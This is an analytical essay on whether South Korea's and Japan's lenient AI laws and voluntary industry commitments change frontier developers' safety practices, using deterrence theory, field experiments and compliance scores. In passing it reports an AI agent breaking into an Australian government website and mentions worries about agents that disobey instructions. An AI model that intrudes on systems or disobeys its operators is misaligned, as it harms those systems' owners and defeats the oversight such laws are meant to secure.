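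Onoda publicly identified X as the company that had received a request. This may have embarrassed X, but it was not a formal naming under the act. No published finding that X had infringed anyone's rights preceded it, and there is no public record since then of such a finding or of guidance to X under Article 16.

Article 16 should also work better against deepfakes than against most frontier risks. The images were public, the victims were identifiable and the infringement had already happened. If a developer failed to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon, there would be no victim yet and probably nothing for the public to see.

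### Which systems need closer scrutiny

By the autumn, the government's own advisers were making similar criticisms of Article 16. On October 28, a working group of seven lawyers, academics and business representatives met at the Cabinet Office to begin the review of the act's operation that the act itself requires. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), the minutes, which do not name speakers, record the view that voluntary information-gathering works in some places and not in others. One member noted that Article 16 presupposes that an infringement has already occurred, and asked whether the state should be able to demand a report when there is only a danger of one. Another pointed out that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and testing without rules.

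According to 日本時事新聞, the group's draft outline of November 18 says that some companies did not cooperate with inquiries the government carried out under Article 16. The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries, so it is unclear whether any frontier developer was involved. Still, it shows that at least some companies felt able to refuse despite the duty to cooperate. The missing names also suggest that the government is reluctant to identify companies even when they do not cooperate.

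The working group also took the first steps toward defining which systems need binding rules. Its officials separated AI systems above a certain level of performance from other systems, and specified risks from other risks. Only high-performance systems that pose a specified risk would call for new legal duties. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the rest.

The November outline gave some details of this scheme. The specified risks are serious disruptions to society that result when people use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, or when AI behaves unexpectedly. A provider would be covered if its AI could play a central part in causing such harm and people in Japan used the service to a certain extent. The same terms would apply to foreign services. A company that only builds someone else's model into its product would probably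 not have the same duties as the model's provider.

The outline gives no threshold for performance. The working group's papers compared California's compute threshold with the EU's, which is ten times lower. One member expected models to need less compute over time and wanted to measure capabilities as well. Until the government settles this, a developer cannot tell whether a given model would be covered.

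Under the outline, a provider of covered AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. As with Article 32 in South Korea, a company would face a penalty only for ignoring a government demand for a report or an instruction to act. On November 27 a government panel set out a draft bill with penalties and a duty on providers of advanced AI services to prevent cyberattacks. According to the news agency Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the government apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the proposed maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison for individuals. Those figures come from a small news site and could change before the bill reaches parliament.

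The developers disagreed about how far the new duties should go. At a hearing on November 11, Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding duties to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It asked that reports under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process count toward any legal reporting duty. Google warned against a rigid approach and duties that apply before release, and wanted incident reports limited mainly to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. OpenAI also took part, but the Cabinet Office did not publish its submission.

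## The case that small penalties leave frontier developers unmoved

People who doubt that low-penalty laws have much effect argue that a company follows a rule only if breaking it would cost more than complying, and that a fine of about $20,000 is too small to deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue. They would expect what happened in Japan, where some companies did not cooperate with government inquiries when there was no penalty for refusing.

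Min, a privacy lawyer, made this case against the Korean act in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the IAPP, after the ministry released its first draft decree in September 2025. Min called the framework "largely an empty shell" and the maximum fine "a nominal sum". The ministry had delayed any consequences through a grace period, which it described in its own documents as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It had also kept the rules narrow by adding no new fields to the list of high-impact AI, setting the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's, and requiring a domestic representative only from the largest foreign companies. Min expected meaningful oversight of AI to come from South Korea's privacy law instead.

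The ministry has not committed to the multi-year grace period that Min expected, but the final decree kept the compute threshold. South Korea has heavier penalties for technology companies in other areas. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum penalty for forcing app developers to use a particular payment system was 3 percent of the relevant revenue, and that a regulator wanted to double it.

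The ministry does not really dispute that the AI act is lenient. *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the ministry's approach as "minimal enforcement" that puts industrial growth ahead of punishment. Ministry officials see the small fines as a way to bring companies into compliance without punishing them.

### What a fine can buy

The theory behind the sceptics' view comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. For a company deciding whether to follow a safety rule, the model comes down to one condition:

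**Comply if C < p × F + L**

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the regulator catches the company and fines it, and F is the fine. L is any other loss the company expects from breaking the rule, such as lost customers.

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion and a 10 percent chance of paying the maximum fine. If L is zero, the developer can justify spending up to a tenth of the fine on compliance.

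| Maximum fine | Time the company needs to take in that much revenue | Compliance spending the fine justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million won (about $20,000) | 13 seconds | $2,000 |
| $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $100,000 |
| 3% of turnover ($1.5 billion) | 11 days | $150 million |

If a safety engineer costs $400,000 a year, the Korean fine justifies paying for little more than one day of that engineer's work. The $1 million fine justifies three months, and the turnover-based fine justifies 375 engineers for a full year.

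Stricter enforcement would do little to change developers' incentives in South Korea, although Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher punishment. Even if the ministry caught and fined every offender, the maximum fine would justify spending only $20,000 on compliance. If compliance cost $1 million a year, the turnover-based fine would justify it even if the chance of being fined were only about 1 in 1,500.

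Even a 10 percent chance overstates the risk of a fine under the Korean act. Article 32 allows a fine only after a developer ignores an order, so a developer that cared only about money would wait for the order and then comply. It would never pay a fine, and it would save the cost of compliance until the order came.

The example includes only one violation, although California's $1 million maximum applies to each violation. It also sets L to zero, and many replies to the sceptics amount to arguments that L is large.

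### Few covered models and little to see

A rule that covers no models cannot lead to a fine. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Korean act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for Article 32. While the decree was still a draft, Asia Business Daily had reported that no model met the compute threshold, though the government expected some to do so soon.

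That earlier claim is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, both well above the threshold. Both models came out before the draft decree. Park cautions that such figures are speculative, and by January the government may have been relying on the decree's other two tests. On the day the act took effect, the government told frontier developers that the act's main safety duty applied to none of them.

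The threshold could also miss dangerous models in the future. Park points out that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the computing power it uses when it runs, which the threshold does not count. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants lighter rules on labelling, also calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk. ITIF would drop the threshold and have South Korea's AI safety institute test models already in use and publish its findings.

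A regulator in a mid-sized market also has trouble seeing how a company trains a model abroad. The South Korean ministry can investigate when it learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint, according to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). Any user in Seoul can notice that a chatbot's output has no label, but if a developer in San Francisco skips a test for dangerous capabilities, probably only its staff will know, and they are unlikely to complain to the ministry.

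A government can depend on developers for information even about incidents that affect the government directly. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. 김 reported in November that the government considered the disclosure insufficient. Under Korea's duty to report incidents, the ministry would still rely on the developer to notice and report them.

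### The cost of arriving late

Safety work can delay a release, and that delay can be by far the largest part of C. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, a tenth of the $50 billion turnover in the example. Each day of delay would then cost about $14 million in revenue, nearly 700 times the maximum Korean fine. Some of that revenue would arrive later, but customers who choose a competitor in the meantime may not come back.

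By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent chance of a fine of 3 percent of turnover would justify a delay of only 11 days. If the sceptics are right about competition, even a large fine may not make a company much more cautious unless it is fairly sure it will have to pay.

In July 2026, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. AI might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind.

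Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped its safety work. In the full policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic warns that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

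Critics of self-regulation include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes him as writing that the AI race will make it harder to focus on the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and that "the only solution is legislation". Lockwood adds that companies have little financial incentive to slow down.

Companies have reason to blame competition for decisions that also make them money, so these statements deserve some suspicion. But Anthropic gave up a promise central to its reputation for safety, which suggests that the pressure is real. A law could relieve that pressure by making every competitor accept the same delay. The Korean act formally covers all developers that serve the Korean market, but a developer that sees little reason to comply will assume the same of its competitors.

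### When a fine becomes a price

Some sceptics go further and argue that a small fine can be worse than none. The best-known evidence is a field experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and left the other four as a control group. Parents at the six centres had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child if they arrived more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The researchers removed the fine at the start of week 17 and kept counting for four more weeks.

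The centres' average numbers of late pick-ups per week were:

| Centres | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled at the centres that fined parents, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that parents learned how the managers would respond to lateness. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the managers introduced a small fine, parents concluded that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine was gone.

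The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse. The fine made it a service, so they could buy as much as they liked without guilt.

The result may not be very general. Gneezy and Rustichini do not expect every fine to have this effect, and they accept that a large enough one would reduce lateness. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented similar situations in an online survey and found that fines reduced how late respondents expected to be. The survey also showed no sign of the shift in moral attitudes that the norms explanation requires. People may not behave as they predict in a survey, so these findings do not refute the field experiment, but they are a reason not to treat "a fine is a price" as a general law.

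The explanation about information also applies fairly well to companies. Before a country has an AI law, a developer that neglects testing can't be sure how the government would react to an accident. A law with a maximum fine of $20,000 could reassure it. But the Korean ministry can also order a company to suspend its service, so the fine is not the worst that can happen to a developer.

The norms explanation is more doubtful for AI developers. Employees can feel guilt even though companies can't, and a safety team might lose an internal argument more easily once the finance department knows the fine for a violation. But many executives and lawyers would hesitate to break a law on purpose, however small the penalty. The parents also knew that the day-care centre would notice when they were late, whereas a developer can hope that nobody will notice a skipped test.

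There is no good evidence so far that a law with small fines has made developers less careful about safety. Anthropic did weaken its safety policy about a month after the Korean act took effect, but it gave competition as the reason. The sceptics' main claim is only that small fines change very little, so it doesn't depend on fines backfiring as they did in the day-care study, where more parents arrived late after a fine was introduced.

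### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of the Korean act can point out that a suspension would cost far more than the fine. Suppose the company in the example earns 2 percent of its turnover, or $1 billion a year, in South Korea. A week's suspension would cost it about $19 million in revenue, more than 900 times the maximum fine. Even a 1 percent chance of such a suspension would justify spending about $190,000 on compliance, compared with $2,000 for a 10 percent chance of the fine.

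Developers may doubt that the ministry would order a suspension. South Korea depends on foreign models, and its government worries about losing them. In August 2026, Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the country's AI strategy council, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha pointed to an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. A government with this fear would probably hesitate to cut off its own companies and citizens, except perhaps after a serious accident. A developer could also usually avoid a suspension by fixing the problem once the ministry began to investigate.

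Being investigated may itself deter companies. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported industry fears that a single investigation could cripple an AI startup. But a frontier developer has enough lawyers to survive one, so the threat is strongest for startups, which matter least to frontier safety.

Another reply is that compliance requires very little extra work from frontier developers because they already test their models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Park considers it a mark of good regulation that developers who invest in the best safety measures comply, often without trying. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), already provides for risk reports and outside review,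 so the company could probably reuse much of that work for an Article 32 filing.

This reply is probably right about much of the testing, but it partly supports the sceptics' point, because such a law would not change what the developer does. Some cost also remains. The law firm Baker Botts says a draft of the Korean safety notice would require developers to file again every year. Translation and legal review alone could easily cost more than the $2,000 that the fine justifies spending in the example.

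Still, Anthropic registered a domestic representative during the grace period. Registering costs little, but something other than the expected fine must have motivated the company to do it.

Finally, some people argue that large companies often obey rules with trivial fines because their lawyers treat legal duties as binding whatever the penalty. This is plausible, but evidence from comparable Korean rules is scarce, and in one case a large company did not comply. In November 2024, the same ministry fined Meta 5 million won (about $3,400) for failing to report an Instagram outage, according to Ko and colleagues. This was the ministry's first enforcement action under new rules on service disruptions. A single violation does not show how often large companies comply, and Meta may have overlooked the duty rather than ignored it. But the outage happened in March and was visible to users, and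 the ministry still took about eight months to issue the fine.

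## The case that weak laws work by means other than fines

Defenders of light AI laws argue that, besides fines, companies respond to officials' questions, to what colleagues and customers expect of them, and to the prospect of stricter rules. Some also think a law can change what a company's staff want to do. Most defenders don't claim that small fines deter large companies.

### The defenders and their interests

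Hiroki Habuka has made the fullest case for Japan's approach. As an official at Japan's economy ministry, he wrote white papers on "agile governance", the idea that a government should keep updating its rules as technology changes. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS recorded two months before the AI Promotion Act passed, he argued that legislators cannot keep pace with AI and that AI mostly amplifies risks that existing laws already cover. He said the government should therefore collect good practices and reports of serious incidents from companies, work out where they need guidance, and provide it. He added that penalties could do harm, because Japanese companies are perhaps "too compliant" and might avoid AI altogether if the rules looked strict.

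Habuka helped design the policy and so has an interest in its success. Habuka also heads the AI Governance Association, a group of nearly 100 mostly Japanese companies that makes policy recommendations.

Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that companies would follow unenforceable guidelines because they know that refusing could damage their reputation, lose them government support or lead to stricter regulation. The government also invites leading companies onto the commissions that draft the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. Yoshinaga concedes that the approach rests on trust and that the government may need stronger measures if trust is not enough. A Japanese state research programme funded Yoshinaga's work.

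Much of this argument is about Japanese companies, but most frontier developers are American. When Habuka worried about excessive compliance, the American interviewer joked that the United States did not have that problem. Yoshinaga expects foreign companies that ignore the guidelines to risk restrictions on their operations, but the AI Promotion Act does not authorize any.

South Korean officials make a more modest case. According to Jie, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, told reporters that the act had passed because "we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". When it announced the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised the "minimum necessary" requirements and said it would use companies' questions and comments to revise the act and its guidelines.

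The ministry has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the industry it regulates. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote in September 2026 that South Korea could not risk slowing AI down while it was catching up, though it also needed brakes that work. According to 안, Bae also promised to prepare a government project to build a frontier model. If that model met the tests in Article 32, the ministry would supervise the safety of a system it had sponsored.

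Frederico Costa, head of AI policy for Asia and the Pacific at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also supports the Korean act's approach. In a speech reported by 김 (2026) in *"같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*, he said South Korea was right to begin with a year of guidance before enforcement, and that he often points other governments to its example. AWS sells the same services in many countries, and Costa's main complaint was the cost of adapting them to each country's rules. He praised the act for giving companies time to adjust, but did not claim that it had made any model safer.

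### Persuasion backed by a threat

The main theory behind the defenders' case comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, an inspector explains the rule and tries to persuade the company to follow it. If that fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

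Ayres and Braithwaite assume that some managers want to behave responsibly and others care only about money. A regulator that begins with punishment turns the first group into opponents, and the second group will exploit a regulator that never punishes. A regulator can deal with both by starting with persuasion and escalating when necessary. Persuasion works on the second group only because they can see that severe sanctions may follow, so a regulator with such sanctions should rarely have to use them.

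The theory also requires steps between advice and the harshest sanction. If a regulator's only serious sanction is drastic, companies will expect it to use that sanction only in the worst cases. South Korea is roughly in this position. The ministry can advise a company or suspend its service, but has little in between except a small fine. The grace period also paused the investigations through which the ministry would normally begin to escalate, and Jie reported that officials might extend the grace period.

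Japan's act includes only guidance, the base of the pyramid. In early 2025, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba had described a plan to issue guidance first and take stronger measures if it failed, according to Habuka's CSIS paper *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. Because the act left out the stronger measures, the only remaining threat was a new law, and official support for one had wavered. In the first half of 2024 the ruling party and the Cabinet Office had both recommended rules for large models, but by February 2025 the government's expert group had dropped the idea.

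A threat of new legislation also gives a developer less reason to cooperate than a threat against that company alone, because Parliament would impose the law on every developer, including those that had cooperated. Suppose a stricter law would cost a developer $50 million a year, and its own cooperation would make that law two percentage points less likely. Cooperating is then worth only $1 million a year to the developer, and it may prefer to leave that to its competitors. The threat has no force against a company that wants the law. Anthropic's support for binding duties in Japan suggests that it is such a company.

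### What a law tells people about each other

The other main theory concerns the expressive effects of law. Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that legislators use laws to make statements as well as to control behaviour, and that these statements can shift social norms. A common example is a rule that dog owners must clean up after their pets, which the police rarely enforce. Neighbours feel entitled to complain, and owners expect complaints if they don't comply.

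Richard McAdams explained how a law could change behavior without enforcement. People want approval but are often unsure what others approve of. Elected legislators have reason to know, so a new law is evidence of public opinion. Someone who learns from the law that most people object to a practice may give it up to avoid their disapproval.

Applied to AI safety, the chain runs as follows:

1. Legislators write into law that developers should assess and reduce serious risks.
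2. A developer's staff and directors learn of the duty.
3. They conclude that people whose opinion they value expect them to fulfil it.
4. They test more carefully in order to keep those people's approval.

The third step is the most likely to fail. An engineer in San Francisco probably cares most about what colleagues, friends and other researchers think, and a vote in Seoul is little evidence of that. These people also cannot see a skipped test the way neighbours can see that a dog owner hasn't cleaned up.

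The law's content also matters. Companies influenced by Japan's act are likely to adopt AI faster, but the act gives them no particular reason to test it more. South Korea's Article 32 states a safety norm, but the government weakened it by saying it didn't think the article covered any existing model.

McAdams also describes how a law can help people coordinate by changing what they expect others to do. This could matter for the race between developers, depending on the kind of race. Suppose two developers each choose between a careful release and a fast one. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units.

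| Its own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast, if overtaking a careful rival pays well | 5 | 2 |
| Fast, if overtaking a careful rival pays less | 3 | 2 |

If overtaking is worth 5, the developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a law that changes only expectations cannot solve it. If overtaking is worth 3, the developer does better by being careful as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful too is more than two-thirds. A law without fines that raised this estimate from 50 to 80 percent would switch the developer's choice from fast to careful.

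It is hard to tell which case is closer to reality. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development to let safety measures catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with the general direction, according to 안. But developers would say this in either case, since in both they would prefer everyone being careful to everyone moving fast. The Korean act is also poorly suited to changing what developers expect of their rivals, because Article 32 filings go only to the ministry, so a developer cannot see whether its rivals have filed.

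### Officials, safety teams and outsiders

Habuka's argument depends mainly on officials learning from companies. A law creates an office, the office asks companies questions, and their answers help it write better guidance, which companies then follow. Habuka's October 2025 CSIS report, *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, presents the AI Promotion Act as a cycle of planning, acting, checking results and revising.

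This process is most likely to fail when companies have to answer candidly. An office that relies on goodwill learns only what companies want to tell it. Habuka warns that companies that disclose information could be criticised for it while those that refuse escape scrutiny. He proposes asking mainly about good practices and limiting who sees sensitive answers.

A law might also help the people inside a company who already want more testing. A safety team that cites a legal duty may find it easier to get staff, computing power or time before a release. The Korean guidelines give such a team specific things to ask for, such as risk assessments by a group independent of the development team. But a manager decides whether to grant these requests, and if a fine is unlikely and the guidelines are not binding, the manager can reasonably hire a lawyer to handle the filing and leave the testing budget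 alone. In Japan, where each company decides which measures suit it, a safety team would have little to cite.

Weak laws could also affect developers through other governments and standards bodies. If these bodies copy a law's definitions, developers meet the same terms everywhere and can build one process around them. South Korea's AI strategy council wants ministries to follow the AI Basic Act when they write their own laws, 조 reported in November. Japan promotes the G7's Hiroshima process abroad, and the process's group of supporters had grown to 58 countries and regions by October 2025, according to Yoshinaga.

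It is hard to show who copied whom. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT cited the American figure of 10²⁶ operations when it chose its compute threshold. Australia's planned safety duties resemble South Korea's, but 김 reported that the Australian government justified them by the danger of AI agents that disobey instructions. Costa recommends South Korea's year without enforcement to other governments, so the country's example could also spread leniency.

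Finally, a law can let the public compare companies. Developers publish what they do, outsiders identify the worst performers, and those companies improve to protect their reputations. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks public naming could be a powerful deterrent in Japan because businesses there value their reputations highly. For frontier safety, though, the first step is missing, because neither country requires developers to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

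Public comparison also conflicts with Habuka's plan for officials to learn from companies. Companies may speak more freely if officials keep their answers confidential, but then nobody else can use those answers to compare the companies. A government can publish some facts and keep others confidential, but this only partly resolves the conflict.

### What each mechanism predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations for the two countries:

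| Mechanism | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of escalation | Little change in 2026, then more filings as the grace period nears its end, unless the ministry extends it | Some refusals while no penalty is likely, and better cooperation once one is |
| Shift in norms | More careful testing soon after the act's passage, even without a threat of enforcement | More use of AI, with little change in testing |
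| Official learning | New guidance that draws on developers' knowledge of frontier risks | The same, but mostly from Japanese companies |
| Support for safety teams | More staff or independent reviews at developers that accept that Article 32 covers them | Almost no effect |
| Shared vocabulary | Other governments adopt distinctive Korean rules, such as the 24-hour incident deadline | Other governments accept Hiroshima reports in place of their own forms |
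| Public comparison | Better labels on AI output, with no effect on frontier testing | An effect only if the government names companies |

Timing is the best way to tell whether developers are responding to threats or to a change in norms. Cooperation driven by threats should rise and fall with the chance of a penalty, while cooperation driven by norms should last even when that chance falls. The refusals reported in Japan fit the threat explanation better. Anthropic's registration in South Korea fits the norms explanation somewhat better, but such an easy step is weak evidence for either.

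### What would count against the defenders

The main objection is that defenders of weak laws can explain any outcome. They can say that the law changed developers' norms if developers improve, or that norms take time to change if they don't. They can also say that the weak law laid the foundation for a stricter one if parliament passes it, or that the weak law was enough if parliament doesn't. Kim's description of the Korean act as a foundation for discussion is especially hard to refute, because discussion of AI would have continued without the act.

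The predictions are only useful if defenders commit to them in advance and set a deadline. Two years after the Korean grace period ends would be reasonable, since developers will have released several generations of models by then. The following findings would then count heavily against particular mechanisms:

- **Threat of escalation:** a developer openly refuses an official request, the government responds firmly, and neither that developer nor its competitors cooperate more afterwards.
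- **Official learning:** the Korean guidelines on frontier models still contain nothing that officials could not have taken from published safety frameworks or foreign laws.
- **Shared vocabulary:** new laws elsewhere use Californian or European definitions and none of the distinctive Korean ones.

Comparing Korea with a country that has no AI statute would also help. India applies its existing laws to AI, as 김 notes. If developers give officials in New Delhi the same test results and incident reports as they give officials in Seoul, the Korean act probably isn't the reason they share them.

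The claims about norms and safety teams depend on what happens inside companies, so the best evidence would come from employees. If the people who planned a developer's tests say that nobody mentioned Korean or Japanese law when they set the budget or decided what to test, both claims are probably wrong for that company. A law could still have influenced them indirectly if another government had copied its rules and the staff knew only the copy.

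## Whether developers keep promises that carry no penalty

Voluntary commitments are the closest thing to a test of these rival views. They carry no fine, and the oldest date from 2023, so they have a longer record than the Korean or Japanese act. The signatories also include the frontier developers that both acts are meant to influence. If these companies took burdensome steps merely because they had promised to, a law with a $20,000 fine might work too.

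### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. They applied only to future models. The July version covered models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

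*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies using what each had published by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the text of the commitments into 30 short excerpts and wrote a test for each. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every test, giving a 1 if the company's own documents contained enough evidence and a 0 if they did not. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

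The average company met 53 percent of the items:

| Signed | Scores (percent of 30 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Palantir 47, Cohere 43, Scale AI 40, Adobe 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The paper gives two different totals for Palantir and Scale AI. The table uses the higher ones, which are consistent with the paper's averages.

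The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes advice on meeting such commitments. But these companies also have the most safety staff and the most reason to write about their models.

Scores differed even more between commitments than between the groups of signatories:

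| Commitment | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92 |
| Publish reports on models | 64 |
| Study risks to society | 55 |
| Share information about risks | 53 |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35 |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 35 |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34 |
| Protect model weights | 17 or 23 |

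The top score is misleading because half the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and received the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

There are two figures for model weights because of another inconsistency in the paper: Palantir's score is zero in the text and 100 percent in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some barely develop models and had few weights to protect. Meta also scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. The three items covered secure storage, limits on staff access and a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of them.

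Scores can vary widely within a single commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations. All 16 belonged to an information-sharing body, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government institute access to their models for testing.

### What the scores leave open

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Still, at least one company met each item on weight security, so some disclosure seems possible without helping thieves.

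A score of 1 can also be fairly weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps and did not subtract points for contradictory behaviour. However, they were stricter than some of the companies. Meta thought publishing material on its models fulfilled the promise to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

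The study also has no baseline for what companies would have done without the commitments, only a record of what they had documented by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the promises better. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

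Companies have since taken further steps to share information with each other, but outsiders still can't tell how much they share. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a ranking of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it didn't name the companies or describe what they had shared.

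### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The next set of promises was easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) lists 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

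Each framework had to define the level at which a risk would become "intolerable". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields. The UK government emphasised at the time that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates were among those making this promise.

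Ten of the original 16 companies published a framework, nine of them by the summit in France. xAI had released only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025, about three months after its own deadline.

The other six did less. As of late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Two of the later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, had also published no framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, more than two years after they signed.

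The deadline probably affected some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their compliance is weak evidence of the deadline's effect. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks within about a week of the summit in France. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the promise made a difference. This is one of the clearest changes attributable to a voluntary commitment, although it is a change in what companies published.

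It is harder to tell whether companies follow these documents. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having implemented most of their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to a survey. The index's reviewers also found that xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions, so a model could cross a threshold without xAI having to do anything.

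### How the promises changed

Developers have since made their frameworks more detailed in some respects. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models it uses only internally. Meta explains more about how it identifies risks and has added provisions on losing control of a model. Anthropic has committed to outside reviews of its risk reports.

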